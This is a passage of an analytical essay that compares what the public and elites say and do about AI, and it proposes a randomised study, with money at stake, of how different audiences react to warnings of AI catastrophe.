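Much of the evidence about the public comes from polls, while the evidence about investors and officials comes mostly from what they bought or ordered. The public would look much keener on AI if we judged it by its actions. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and small investors bought Anthropic's shares.

Loakman and Lin found this mismatch within a single survey. Of 212 members of the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and more than half used chatbots in their free time. At least a third must therefore have done both:

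83% + 50% − 100% = 33%

The participants were mostly Europeans in their thirties and forties, recruited through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange website. About 30% of the public group worked in technology. The exact figures won't apply to the whole population, but people can clearly use chatbots and still think they do harm.

Using ChatGPT while fearing an AGI catastrophe is no more irrational than buying AI shares while wanting strict rules on AI, because one person who stops using ChatGPT has almost no effect on whether anyone builds AGI.

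| | What they say | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | About 60% of Americans worry more that AI regulation will be too lax than too strict (Pew, 2024) | Use chatbots, buy some AI shares, vote against data centres |
| Elites | 74% of local US officials think the government should regulate AI (Hatz and colleagues, 2023) | Buy AI shares, promote American leadership, restrict some models |

In each column, the two rows look fairly similar. Most people in both groups say they want regulation, and both groups have used or bought AI while sometimes restricting it. The claim that publics hear danger while elites hear opportunity looks strongest when we compare the public's words with the elites' deeds.

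The mismatch can't explain everything, because Pew asked both groups the same questions and still found a 39-point gap in optimism. The public's votes against data centres also had real consequences for AI companies, although most of the objections were about bills and land use.

People grouped together as "elites" also disagree a great deal. David Sacks opposed the restrictions that officials in the same administration imposed, and more than 1,200 AI company employees asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that could hurt their employers. Karger and colleagues found that forecasts differed much more within each group than between groups, so knowing that someone was an economist or an AI company employee was little help in predicting their forecast. Their study was about economic growth and jobs, however, and reactions to catastrophe warnings may divide more sharply by profession.

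### A study that could decide between the explanations

Researchers would need to recruit voters, fund managers and security officials, then have a random half of each group read the same warning and the other half read a neutral article about AI. All participants would then estimate the chance of catastrophe and the value of AI if it goes well, and say how much they trust the people in charge and whether they support restraint, investment or a race with China.

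The closest existing study is Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which randomly gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Even Aschenbrenner's text and the WIRED article produced similar reactions. But only 87 people got beyond the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The survey also had no public sample for comparison, and nobody had to give anything up to support their answer.

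The survey by Hatz and colleagues comes closest to a study of officials' reactions over time. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the share of local officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. As AI became more prominent, these officials seem to have responded more to its dangers than to its opportunities. But the survey can't separate the effect of warnings from that of ChatGPT itself, and 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

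A study that could decide between these explanations would also need a choice with real money at stake. Participants could keep a sum of money, invest it in AI shares, or give some of it to a campaign for limits on AI or to one for American leadership in AI. A hundred dollars would mean little to a fund manager, so the researchers could offer $10,000 and carry out the choices of one participant in a hundred, at the same average cost. Ethics rules may prevent officials from accepting money, so to keep the choice the same for everyone, any cash and investment profits could go to a charity that the participant picks.

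That arrangement would remove the participants' financial interest, so it could help test the self-interest explanation. The researchers could pay a random half of the voters and fund managers directly. If those participants put much more into AI shares than the rest, and the warning affected their choices differently, self-interest would be part of the cause. The researchers could also randomly vary the warnings. Some could describe an accident and others an enemy attack, to test whether officials think about China even when the warning involves no adversary. Some could put a company in charge of the technology and others a government agency, to test the effect of trust.

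The main difficulty is the number of participants. Suppose answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, and the researchers want to know whether a warning changes one audience's views by a quarter of a point more than another's. A common rule of thumb gives:

people per group = 32 × (1 ÷ 0.25)² = 512

Each audience has two groups, so the study would need about 1,000 fund managers and 1,000 security officials, and more for each extra version of the warning. Field got responses from about 10% of the experts contacted by email. At that rate, getting 1,000 fund managers would take about 10,000 invitations.

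Expanding an existing panel might be cheaper. The 2026 survey of experts, superforecasters and the public belongs to a monthly series that also includes industry leaders and policy researchers. The organisers could add a randomised warning to one of its rounds, though they would still have to recruit the fund managers and security officials.
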